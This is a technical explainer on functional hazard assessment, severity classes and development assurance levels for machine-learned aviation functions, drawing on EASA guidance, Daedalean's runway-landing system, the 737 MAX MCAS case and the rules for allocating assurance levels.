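# Functional hazard assessment and assurance levels for machine-learned functions in aviation

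## How aircraft systems are assessed for safety, and where a trained model fits

In a functional hazard assessment (FHA), engineers list the ways each aircraft function can go wrong and grade each one by how badly it would affect the aircraft and the people aboard. They do this before anyone builds the equipment, because the grades determine how rigorous its development must be. Development assurance levels (DALs) specify that rigor, from A, the most rigorous, to E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety.

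The method was developed for equipment that people specify and program, whereas a machine learning model gets its behaviour from training on examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out how it expects to handle such models in a concept paper, Issue 02 of which appeared in March 2024. The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are drafting a standard through a joint committee. Both efforts raise the question of whether engineers may build a learned component to a lower assurance level if they surround it with a monitor, a backup or a second channel.

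One of EASA's use cases, the Visual Landing System from the Swiss company Daedalean, illustrates the vocabulary. It helps the pilot of a small aircraft land in daylight and clear weather. A camera on the nose films the ground ahead, a neural network finds the runway in the image, and a display shows how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path.

### Errors, failures and failure conditions

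In regulators' guidance on system safety, an error is a mistake by a person, such as a wrong or missing requirement, a bad design, or a slip by a pilot or mechanic. A failure is an event that leaves a component unable to work as intended, whether it produces wrong output or none. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or its occupants and can result from either failures or errors.

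If Daedalean's engineers never collected images of runways under a low sun, that would be an error, whereas a camera sensor that degrades and sends distorted images is a failure. Either could lead to the same failure condition, in which a pilot on final descent follows guidance that points short of the runway.

Engineers treat hardware failures and software errors differently. Hardware fails at random, so they can estimate how often a part will fail per flight hour and calculate the odds of two independent parts failing together. Software does not wear out, but a faulty line of code gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, and every copy of the program contains the same fault. As EASA describes existing practice, analysts therefore do not assign software a failure rate. Their probability calculations cover the hardware that runs the code and the reliability of its inputs.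 For the code itself, they rely on a recognised development process. They also accept that an error may get through, so they use common mode analysis to look for places where one error could defeat several parts at once. Level A requires more checking than level C, but neither level can be converted into a number of errors per flight hour.

### From hazard assessment to final assessment

In the FHA, analysts ask what would happen if each function stopped working, worked incorrectly or acted when it should not, and whether the crew would notice. For the landing system, a blank display in clear daylight is far less serious than guidance that looks plausible but is wrong.

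The preliminary system safety assessment (PSSA) tests a proposed design against that list. Analysts work backwards from each failure condition, often with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could produce it. From this they derive requirements for how reliable the hardware must be, what assurance level each function and item needs, and which parts must be independent of one another. If a single fault can cause a catastrophe, the designers must change the design. In the final system safety assessment (SSA), analysts check evidence from the finished system against those requirements.

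EASA keeps this sequence for systems with a trained model and adds to it. After the FHA, the applicant (the company seeking approval) sets safety objectives, sketches a preliminary architecture that could meet them and allocates an assurance level. EASA's list continues with work specific to the model:

- choosing measures of its performance
- analysing what happens when inputs fall outside the conditions it was designed for
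- classifying the sources of uncertainty and mitigating their effects
- identifying the ways the item that holds the model can fail.

The applicant also derives safety requirements, including requirements for independence. The architecture comes before the assurance level in this list, which is why an applicant can argue for a lower level. The rigour a component needs depends partly on what else in the design can prevent its wrong output from affecting the aircraft.

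Assessment continues after approval, using data from operations. For the landing system, EASA suggests comparing its outputs with GPS and, where available, a radio-based instrument landing system. Discrepancies too large to be explained by the known precision of those systems would then help determine which data to record.

### The standards and the regulators

Four documents govern most of this work on aircraft.

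| Document | European twin | What it governs | Publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP4754B | ED-79B | Development of aircraft and systems, including architecture and the assignment of assurance levels | SAE and EUROCAE |
| ARP4761A | ED-135 | Methods of safety assessment, including the FHA, PSSA and SSA | SAE and EUROCAE |
| DO-178C | ED-12C | Development of software | RTCA and EUROCAE |
| DO-254 | ED-80 | Development of complex electronic hardware | RTCA and EUROCAE |

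Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, in *ML meets aerospace* (2024), describe how the safety assessment supplies failure conditions and criticality levels to the system development process, which follows ARP4754B. That process produces system requirements and an architecture. Engineers then allocate the requirements to software, developed under DO-178C, and hardware, developed under DO-254. Air traffic management has its own software standards and its own scales, the SWAL and the AL, on which 1 is the most rigorous level.

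None of the four documents is law. The binding rules essentially require worse failure conditions to be less likely, and regulators recognise particular standards as an acceptable way of meeting those rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this through advisory circulars (ACs), and EASA through acceptable means of compliance (AMC). For example, they recognise DO-178C in AC 20-115D and AMC 20-115D, and DO-254 in AC 20-152A and AMC 20-152A. A manufacturer may propose another route, but it has to persuade the regulator to accept it. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), which adds explanation to parts of ARP4754B, also contains recommendations and no regulatory requirements.

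### Why a trained model fits badly

DO-178C depends on traceable links from system requirements to code. Engineers break system requirements into software requirements, refine those until they are detailed enough to code from, and then write the code. A reviewer can check which requirement any line serves. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercise, which tends to reveal code that serves no stated purpose.

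ADIMA, a small system that Luettig and colleagues built, shows where training breaks this chain. It uses a small neural network with one hidden layer to recognise which light-emitting diode (LED) is connected to an avionics module from the LED's curve of voltage against current. The C code that runs the network is ordinary software, independent of the particular model, and DO-178C applies to it as usual. But the network tells a red LED from a green one using weights and biases that a script exports from the training software, and nobody wrote a requirement for any individual value.

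The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, founded in 2019, began with this problem. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is a statement of concerns that compares existing software, hardware and system standards with a typical machine learning development process. (EUROCAE's edition, ER-022, is dated 31 December 2020; SAE issued its own on 30 April 2021.) The committee summarised the gap for the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Conventional engineering starts from knowledge, expressed as requirements and models, while machine learning starts from data. People design conventional software so that others can explain and audit it, but they cannot directly understand the design of a complex model. Source code traces to functional requirements, but the low-level design produced by training does not, or not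 directly.

These concerns are not equally serious for every model. Larger models are harder to understand, so a network as small as ADIMA's is much easier to follow than one that reads camera images. But even the smallest network lacks a clear link to requirements. This problem is tied to the reason for using machine learning, which is that some tasks are too hard to specify. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as an example of a task that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. EASA (2026) makes a milder claim, telling Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that requirements passed down from the system may not fully describe a learned behaviour.

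Using a trained model changes much less at the level of the whole system. Wrong landing guidance endangers an aircraft whether a neural network or a hand-written program computed it, so engineers can still carry out an FHA, although a model may introduce new causes of the same failure condition. EASA holds that the principles of safety assessment still apply, but that the design layers that depend on learning need new methods. It calls these methods learning assurance, meaning planned actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. SAE International and EUROCAE also keep the system-level standards in place and intend their draft to fill the gap below the system level.

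### The ML constituent

Both EASA and the committee define a boundary around the model to mark where the new methods apply. EASA divides a system into subsystems, at least one of which is AI-based. That subsystem contains at least one "AI/ML constituent", or ML constituent for short. The constituent is a bounded collection of hardware or software items that together support one function of the subsystem. At least one item holds a trained model, and the others do the conventional processing before and after it.

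Daedalean's system has three subsystems: the camera, the image processing and the cockpit display. Only the image processing uses machine learning, and conventional software still prepares the images and tracks and filters the results. EASA lists 22 functions at the lowest level of the breakdown and assigns two of them to the neural network. The network finds the runway's position in an image and computes its geometry from a cropped image. Conventional parts do everything else, including monitoring the sensors and determining whether to enable the output.

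The SAE and EUROCAE draft defines the constituent a little differently, as one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". It may contain several items, as in EASA's scheme, or form only part of one. EASA caps the assurance levels of items inside the constituent and forbids reducing them there, so the credit given for a check on the network's output may depend on whether the check is inside or outside the constituent.

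### The operational design domain

Engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to detailed requirements, so they need a precise description of the conditions in which it should work. Aviation has always recorded operating conditions, but EASA considers this practice too loose for the purpose. It therefore asks for an operational domain (OD) for the system and a more detailed operational design domain (ODD) for the constituent. The ODD lists the operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and any dependencies between them, such as when one parameter's permitted range depends on another's value.

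For the landing system, the OD includes altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds at least brightness and contrast, because the network's only input is images of 512 by 512 pixels. Developers use the ODD to choose training and test data, and later to judge whether the data in service still resemble what the model was built for.

ADIMA illustrates what can happen beyond the boundary. Its classifier made no mistakes on the training and validation data. But it could only output LED colours, so it misclassified every measurement that Luettig and colleagues gave it from electric motors and empty sockets, mostly with complete confidence.

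An ODD can also be incomplete. EASA uses "novelty" for data that fall within every listed range but would have fallen outside the ODD if the developers had thought of one more parameter. Smoke drifting across a runway might be an example, if nobody had listed smoke. Developers still have no settled way to derive the ODD from the operational domain and keep the two traceable to each other. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats this as a key remaining challenge and finds EASA's guidance on it limited.

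### AI levels and assurance levels

EASA also sorts AI-based systems into numbered levels, which readers easily confuse with assurance levels. An AI level describes how authority is shared between a person and a machine. An assurance level describes how much rigour the developers owe. Issue 02 uses these AI levels:

| AI level | What the system does | Authority left to the human user |
|---|---|---|
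| 1A | Supports gathering and analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Supports decisions | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically, under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically, under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

The applicant classifies a system by the highest level it reaches, and chooses the higher level when in doubt. EASA now also describes a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision. Issue 02 gives no guidance for Level 3, but EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 that covers it, with comments due by 12 August 2026.

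Daedalean's system is at Level 1A because it only displays information and recommends no action. However, a pilot flying by hand who trusts a wrong glide path can fly the aircraft into the ground. For this use case, EASA assumes that the system can contribute to failure conditions up to Hazardous, the second most severe class. That class ordinarily requires assurance level B, the second most rigorous, before any reduction allowed for the system's architecture.

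The scales tend to rise together. If Daedalean connected its system to an autopilot, EASA would expect the applicant to consider more severe failure conditions, and the AI level would probably rise to 2 or higher. But the assurance level depends on what the function is for. Luettig and colleagues place ADIMA at level D when it identifies cabin lights and at level A when it identifies emergency lights, even though the recognition task is the same.

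## Failure conditions of a learned function and how severe they are

EASA assumes that Daedalean's landing system can contribute to failure conditions up to Hazardous, and this severity class largely determines how carefully the company must develop the system. In the FHA, engineers choose the severity class of each failure condition from a scale that regulators define.

### Five classes of severity

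The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines five classes of failure condition for large aeroplanes and limits how often each may occur. EASA's counterpart, AMC 25.1309, uses the same classes and the same limits for the three worst.

| Class | Aircraft | Passengers and cabin crew | Pilots | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on safety | Inconvenience | No extra work | No limit |
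| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work, or discomfort | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Distress, or too much work to perform tasks reliably | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
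| Catastrophic | Usually lost | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

"Multiple" means two or more. Unless other guidance applies, a failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing also counts as catastrophic.

Analysts calculate the hourly probability of a failure condition by dividing its probability during an average flight by the flight's length in hours. For two-hour flights, the limit is about one flight in 50,000 for a major condition, one in 5 million for a hazardous condition, and one in 500 million for a catastrophic one. The FAA allows a small overshoot, by a factor of two for major conditions and three for hazardous and catastrophic ones, and requires no calculation for minor ones. It also prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, regardless of probability.

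The FAA first attached numbers to these terms in 1982, when aircraft were acquiring more systems whose failure could destroy them. It meant the numbers to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. They limit how often the failure condition as a whole may occur, not how often a neural network misreads an image. Small aircraft, such as the Cessna 182 on which Daedalean mounted its camera, come under separate rules, though engineers use the same class names for their failure conditions.

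### How engineers fill in a row

An FHA is mostly a long table. Applicants can fill it in from service experience, engineering and operational judgement, or a methodical examination of each function. The FAA wants them to update it as the design develops. Grading severity always requires judgement, even where analysts later calculate probabilities.

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) includes such a table for Daedalean's system, published after a year's research with the FAA. The paper divides the system into functions for detecting a runway, providing guidance to land on it, and monitoring the system itself. For the guidance function, it covers loss and error, each with and without a warning to the crew. The row for a wrong output without a warning reads roughly as follows.

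| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Provide guidance to land on a runway |
| Failure condition | Erroneous landing guidance, with no indication to the crew |
| Flight phase | Descent, approach, landing |
| Effect | The guidance seems correct. The crew detect the problem by looking outside, correct the approach path and land by other means |
| Class | Major |
| Rationale | Large reduction of safety margins and more work for the crew |
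| Assumption | The crew use the system in daytime and good visibility, within the flight manual's limits |

In the effect column, Balduzzi and colleagues describe a wrong line on a display and predict that the crew will notice it and recover. The severity class depends on that prediction at least as much as on the size of the error.

Before they could write rows like this, they had to translate the ways in which a detector goes wrong into loss and error. They list five:

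- The system takes something else for a runway.
- It misses a runway that is in view.
- It loses a runway that it was tracking.
- It takes too long to start tracking.
- It reports a wrong position relative to the runway.

When the system loses track, it extrapolates the aircraft's position for a short time, during which its guidance may drift, and then stops giving guidance. A reported position counts as wrong if its error exceeds the specified limit or if the system's reported uncertainty is too small to account for the error. Conventional landing aids also have specified accuracy limits, but a network that learns to estimate its own uncertainty can get that estimate wrong as well.

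Besides grading each row separately, engineers must check what happens when one cause produces several failure conditions. The FAA warns that conditions that are minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

### Runway guidance in three uses

In a simplified version of the system, a camera locates the runway and a computer turns the runway's position into landing guidance. A manufacturer might offer it for three uses. The first is advice in good visibility, which supplements what the pilot sees through the windscreen. The second is a displayed path that the pilot follows by hand, perhaps in haze, with no dependable view of the runway until late in the approach. The third is automatic landing, in which an autopilot takes the guidance directly and nobody routinely compares it with the view outside.

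The classes below are illustrative. No regulator has assigned them, and a real applicant would have to justify each one.

| Failure condition | Advice in good visibility | Guidance the pilot follows | Automatic landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Minor | Major | Major |
| Detected error | Minor | Major | Major |
| Undetected misleading guidance | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

Total loss here means the guidance disappears and the pilot or autopilot detects the loss. In clear weather, the pilot lands by eye. A pilot who was depending on the display has to break off the approach close to the ground, which is significantly more work. Total loss has the same severity class for automatic landing, assuming the autopilot can climb away without the camera.

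A detected error has much the same effect as total loss of the function, because the system warns the crew or the autopilot that its output is unreliable and withdraws the guidance.

Undetected misleading guidance is far worse, because the aircraft keeps following it. If an autopilot is in control, the guidance can lead a healthy aircraft into the ground, an accident called controlled flight into terrain. The Hazardous class for guidance that the pilot follows is the most debatable entry in the table. It assumes that the pilot usually sees the ground in time to recover, but with almost no margin. A regulator who doubted that could reasonably classify the condition as Catastrophic.

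Existing rules for conventional automatic landing treat loss and undetected error just as differently. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) and the rules that follow it cover "fail-passive" systems, which hand back control without upsetting the aircraft when they fail. Such a system may lose automatic control below the decision height (the height at which the crew must commit to landing or go around) as often as once in a thousand approaches. But it must automatically detect any failure condition that is not extremely remote and neutralise it before it significantly affects the flight path.

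Most cameras on aircraft today are closest to the advisory use. Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* notes that they help pilots understand their surroundings but "rarely provide operational credit", meaning having them seldom gets an operator permission to fly an approach.

### What the published assessments classified

Balduzzi and colleagues focused their assessment on the advisory use and included full autonomy as an example outside the scope of their project. They did not grade the flight phases separately.

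| Failure condition | Advisory | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of guidance, announced | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of guidance, unannounced | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, detected | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, undetected | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of the monitoring function | Major | Catastrophic |
| False alarms from the monitoring function | Minor | Minor |

Their classes for undetected wrong guidance match the illustrative ones at both ends. They rate announced loss of guidance in an autonomous aircraft as only Minor because they assume the aircraft has another way to land. Without one, the loss would need a more severe class, even with the same camera and network.

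Losing the monitor is about as serious as the worst error it should have caught. This agrees with FAA guidance, which classifies the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition that is major unless the applicant can show otherwise.

EASA's concept paper covers the same system in the same advisory use, also in daytime and good visibility, but its maximum severity is Hazardous, one class above the worst advisory entry in the table. EASA adopted that maximum "for the purpose of this use case discussion". It did not classify each failure condition, so the paper does not explain the higher severity. Instead, EASA referred readers to the FHA by Balduzzi and colleagues and to an earlier one from its own project with Daedalean.

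The two assessments of this product may differ by one class because of how the Major row is worded. Balduzzi and colleagues justify Major by a "large reduction of safety margins", but under the FAA's definitions for large aeroplanes a large reduction is Hazardous, and Major requires only a significant one. Another possible reason is that EASA assumed the crew was less likely to notice the failure. For large aeroplanes, a difference of one class would change the permitted probability by a factor of a hundred. A developer who planned for Major would have to redo a good deal of work if the regulator assumed Hazardous.

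Flight tests have not settled the disagreement. Daedalean flew eighteen approaches in Florida in March 2021 with FAA researchers present, and two of the conditions in the FHA occurred. On the first flight, the system temporarily lost its function during two approaches. The monitor that should have announced this did not exist yet, so Balduzzi and colleagues counted it as an unannounced loss, which is Minor. On the second flight, the guidance was slightly inaccurate, again without a warning, which corresponds to the Major row. Eighteen approaches can show that a failure condition is possible, but not how a pilot who was not expecting a test would have dealt with a larger error.

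### Does the class depend on how the function works?

Many engineers hold that the severity of a failure depends on the function, not on the technology used to implement it. This view has good support from the FAA, which says that failure conditions identified at the level of the whole aeroplane do not depend on how designers implement the functions or arrange the systems.

On the second Florida flight, for example, the inaccurate guidance came from wrong data in a runway database, not from the neural network. Balduzzi and colleagues included the database in their fault tree for misleading guidance, along with several other causes. The system could lock on to the wrong runway or to something that is not a runway, it could extrapolate from an old position, or the crew could select the wrong runway. All of these causes lead to the same failure condition, though only some involve machine learning.

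Systems without a learned component can also have hazards of the highest severity. The *GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment Report* covers conventional guidance that uses satellite signals and a station at the airport that corrects them. The report assigns severity 1 to an aircraft departing from the correct final approach path, because this could lead to controlled flight into terrain.

But the FAA limits its claim to the aeroplane level. To find failure conditions at the system level, it tells applicants to examine how they have implemented the functions, partly to discover behaviour with unintended consequences. It also lets them consider factors that would alleviate a failure, including the crew's ability to recognise it. Whether a crew can recognise a wrong output depends on what that output looks like, which in turn depends on the technology.

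Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, assessed a second Daedalean product, a camera system that detects other aircraft. In its advisory use, they classed an unannounced total loss as Major when no other aircraft is on a collision course, and as Hazardous when one is. The equivalent loss in the landing system is only Minor. A pilot can tell that something is wrong when runway guidance is missing, but cannot tell a failed traffic detector from a working one that has found no aircraft.

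Cima and colleagues note a related difficulty with individual errors. When the detector reports an aircraft, the pilot can confirm the report at once from an enlarged picture, but when it reports none, it is much harder to give the pilot convincing grounds for believing that no aircraft is there.

Daedalean's landing system relies on the same kind of check. When it mistakes another object for a runway, it shows the crew a thumbnail of the object. Balduzzi and colleagues rate this error as Minor because the crew can see that the picture does not match, so the rating depends on the thumbnail being shown. Even with the thumbnail, the crew may have trouble spotting a smaller error, such as a runway edge placed slightly too far to one side, which shifts the computed path without making the picture look wrong.

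A network's confidence score is not a reliable warning of error. If a well-calibrated network assigns 70% confidence to a large number of classifications, about 30% of them should be wrong. Cima and colleagues report that modern networks are often poorly calibrated unless developers correct them after training. When a network is overconfident, errors that would otherwise be detected go undetected, and an FHA assigns undetected errors a higher severity class.

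A wrong glide path is no more dangerous when a neural network produces it than when a conventional landing aid does. Severity doesn't depend on the technology, as long as engineers have described the failure condition completely, including what the crew can see and hear while it happens. But they cannot replace a conventional landing aid with a trained model and keep the severity classes from the finished FHA. Those classes may depend on failures the crew could recognise, such as a frozen needle or a warning flag across the dial.

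### An assumed pilot response that failed

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a conventional flight-control function on the 737 MAX, with no machine learning. The airliner's new engines tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). When a sensor's reading of this angle was too high during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

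According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's FHA classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, even if the system moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it with ordinary use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

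Boeing tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and they felt the control column grow heavier. Because Boeing was interested in the response "regardless of underlying cause", it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could set off MCAS. The pilots therefore did not have to deal with the warnings that such a reading also triggers, including the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

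Three airline crews faced repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, an automatic flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018, a Lion Air crew eventually cut off the electric trim, flew on with manual trim and landed. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people aboard died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft remained out of trim. The flight data suggest that the crew later restored the electric trim. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

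NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the pilots in both accidents did not respond as Boeing and the FAA had expected. The NTSB was not analysing the pilots' actions, and it acknowledged that other factors played a part. FAA (2021) listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the aircraft's first safety issue, followed by the repeated MCAS commands. Predicting pilot behaviour more accurately would therefore not have fixed the design, but it might have shown how much the design needed fixing, because a higher severity class would have brought stricter requirements.

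The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. According to Reuters, the panel found that the certification documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It also criticised the lack of a unified analysis that started from the function and worked down.

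The simulator test matters most for the argument about severity. Boeing reproduced the effect without the cause, which seems to be what an FHA calls for. But the same cause also triggered alerts, which Boeing left out, and these made the effect it did reproduce harder to recognise. The alerts belonged in the effect column all along, as a defender of the principle could argue, but an analyst could only have put them there by asking what would make MCAS activate.

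### Taking credit for a crew's detection

Regulators let applicants count on pilots to respond to failures. FAA guidance sets three conditions: the system must give the indication in all relevant situations, the crew must recognise it, and there must be a reasonable expectation that they can act successfully in time. Applicants should also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, and may not use crew action as a substitute for sound design.

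Credit for the crew's response is close to all or nothing. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If specialists judge that the crew can recognise a failure and respond without excessive work, the analysis assumes that the response succeeds. It may therefore treat a pilot who would catch nine in ten wrong glide paths as one who would catch them all. That is a large difference for a failure condition that must occur less than once in several million flights.

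After the MCAS accidents, investigators wanted better evidence for such judgements. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB criticized the FAA for permitting assumptions about pilots without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the NTSB also recommended developing "robust tools and methods" for validating those assumptions. Congress instructed that applicants document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA's 2024 circular carries out that instruction.

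For a learned component, the evidence has to begin with the errors the model actually makes. These may be less obvious than a two-degree shift in the glide path, which a test engineer can easily introduce in a simulator to count how many pilots notice. They may also come at bad moments, since mist or a low sun could mislead the network and make it harder for the pilot who is supposed to check it to see. Sometimes the pilot has the better view. On Daedalean's second test flight, the camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its images darker than the scene looked to the people on board. Finding out which case is typical requires collecting the errors and the conditions in which they occur, then replaying both to pilots with every other display and alert working as it would in flight.

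EASA already asks for something similar with conventional guidance. Under *CS AWO.B.SACATI.119 General*, which covers one kind of low-visibility approach, the pilot has to recognise some failures of navigation facilities outside the aircraft by noticing a mismatch with the view through the windscreen. Applicants should show that pilots can do this using the visual references actually available on such a runway. If the crew must then start a missed approach, the analysis should allow a standard one-second delay after they detect the problem.

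The effect of habit on pilots' alertness is harder to test. Cima and colleagues explicitly assume that pilots with a traffic detector will stay as alert to other aircraft as they were without one. They left verification of their FHA entries outside the project's scope, as Balduzzi and colleagues did for the landing system. The assumption about alertness is most plausible in the first weeks of use. After several hundred correct approaches, a pilot has good reason to trust the display and less reason to check it, so a more reliable model could make pilots less likely to catch its remaining errors.

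In the runway example, whether a false path is Major or Hazardous in the advisory use depends on whether pilots notice it. If pilots in good visibility reliably notice it, Major is defensible. If they tend to follow it until the ground looks wrong, the function is in practice guidance, whatever the flight manual calls it, and the manufacturer should classify the failure as Hazardous.

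## From severity to assurance level, and how architecture can lower it

The starting assurance level depends on the worst failure condition that an error in the function could cause. For a false landing path, the manufacturer starts from level B if the condition is classified as Hazardous and level C if it is classified as Major.

| Worst failure condition | Starting level |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A |
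| Hazardous | B |
| Major | C |
| Minor | D |
| No safety effect | E |

In 2016 EASA proposed adding this correspondence to its guidance for large aeroplanes. According to EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), GE Aviation and Boeing agreed that it matched existing practice, but several companies objected to the proposed text. Airbus did not accept that an assurance level was a safety objective. Thales feared that readers would take the list as final, although industry rules also permitted other combinations for a catastrophic condition, such as one part at level A and two at level C. EASA withdrew the list and adopted wording suggested by Airbus and Thales, which says that the level should be commensurate with severity but that "credit can be taken from system architecture".

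Engineers often call this credit a "reduction" because a function can end up with a lower level than the larger function it belongs to. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a talk given at an FAA conference while the rules were still in draft, calls the word a misnomer and refers to assigning levels instead.

### Functions, items and failure sets

A function and the software or hardware that implements it have separate assurance levels. The function development assurance level (FDAL) determines how rigorously engineers define the function's requirements and check that they are right. The item development assurance level (IDAL) determines how rigorously they develop the software or hardware. For software, the IDAL is the DO-178C level.

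MCAS shows why the distinction matters. Its software met its requirements, but the requirements were flawed. More rigorous coding would not have helped, because the mistake was made in developing the requirements, which is work that the FDAL governs.

ARP4754A, which SAE and EUROCAE published in 2010, contained the detailed rules for assigning both levels. In December 2023 the two bodies moved those rules to SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) and kept the general principles in ARP4754B.

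The rules apply to functional failure sets, which are groups of functions or items whose errors or failures together lead to a given failure condition. If any one member of a set works correctly, that set does not produce the condition. *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels* (Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2015) treats these sets as equivalent to the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the event at the top.

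If a set has only one member, that member needs the full assurance level for the failure condition. If it has several independent members, engineers may choose between two options.

| Failure condition | Only one member | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One member at A, the others at C or higher | Two members at B, the others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | B | One member at B, the others at D or higher | Two members at C, the others at D or higher |
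| Major | C | One member at C, the others at E or higher | Two members at D, the others at E or higher |

Sorokos and colleagues condense the table into a formula by numbering the levels from 4 for A down to 0 for E. If the failure condition demands level *k*, option 1 requires one member at *k* and the rest at *k* − 2 or above. Option 2 requires two members at *k* − 1 and the rest at *k* − 2 or above. In comments to EASA, Garmin quoted the same rule for catastrophic conditions from ARP4754A, and Textron Aviation listed the same levels for option 2 in all three classes.

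No member can drop more than two levels, however many members the set has. Adding five monitors to a component therefore lowers its level no further than adding one good monitor. Engineers also cannot apply the options twice, first to the functions and then to the items, to bring part of a catastrophic set down to level D.

The levels in the table are also minimums, because most items contribute to more than one failure condition and must meet the strictest level any of them requires. Suppose a monitor and the computer it watches belong to the same catastrophic set, and the computer is at level A. That set would allow the monitor to be at level C. But if the monitor could create a hazardous condition on its own, by switching off a healthy computer at a bad moment, it would need level B.

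The choice for one set can therefore restrict the choice for another. Sorokos and colleagues give an example with four parts, which the following table adapts.

| Parts that must fail together | Consequence for the levels |
|---|---|
| Part 1 alone | Part 1 needs A |
| Parts 1 and 2 | Part 2 can drop to C, because part 1 is at A |
| Parts 2 and 3 | Part 3 needs A, because part 2 is at C |
| Parts 2, 3 and 4 | Part 4 can drop to C, because part 3 is at A |

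With invented costs of 50 for level A, 40 for B and 20 for C, this assignment costs 140, against 200 for four parts at level A. Pairing A with C costs 70 and pairing B with B costs 80, so option 1 is cheaper at these prices. Real systems can have hundreds of thousands of possible assignments, so Sorokos and colleagues automated the search. Bieber, Delmas and Seguin had already expressed the ARP4754A rules as a formal theory in *DALculus* (2011) and built a tool to check or optimise an assignment.

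### Two kinds of independence

Both options apply only to independent members. The rules distinguish functional independence from item development independence because each protects against a different mistake.

Two functions are functionally independent if they differ enough that the same mistake in the requirements is unlikely to affect both. Wheel brakes and reverse thrust both slow an aircraft on the runway, but misunderstanding tyre friction would not lead an engineer to write a wrong requirement for the engines. Two items have item development independence if developers build them separately enough that the same mistake in design or coding is unlikely to appear in both.

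Aviation authorities in Brazil, Canada, Europe and the United States spent three years agreeing on how to examine shared errors in critical systems. Their report, the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* (2025), gives some guidance on how different two functions must be to count as independent. Writing the same requirement once as text and once as a diagram does not make them independent. A simpler backup that behaves differently and uses fewer sensors is more likely to qualify. The authorities concede that clear criteria are hard to establish.

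They are equally strict about software. If two lanes of a controller run code built with different compilers, an error in one compiler should not make both lanes fail. But lanes built from the same source code share its errors, and even separately written programs can share a mistake in the requirements they implement.

Each kind of independence therefore supports a lower level only for the work it protects from shared errors. If a failure condition is catastrophic and two teams write separate programs from one set of requirements, the programs may qualify for lower IDALs, but the function stays at level A because a wrong requirement would affect both programs. If two different functions run inside one program instead, the functions may qualify for lower FDALs, but the program stays at level A because a coding error could disable both.

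Developers also have to show that the two members of the pair are independent. For a catastrophic condition, the ARP4754A passage that Garmin quoted requires this work to be done at level A, even when neither member is at level A.

### A controller with a monitor

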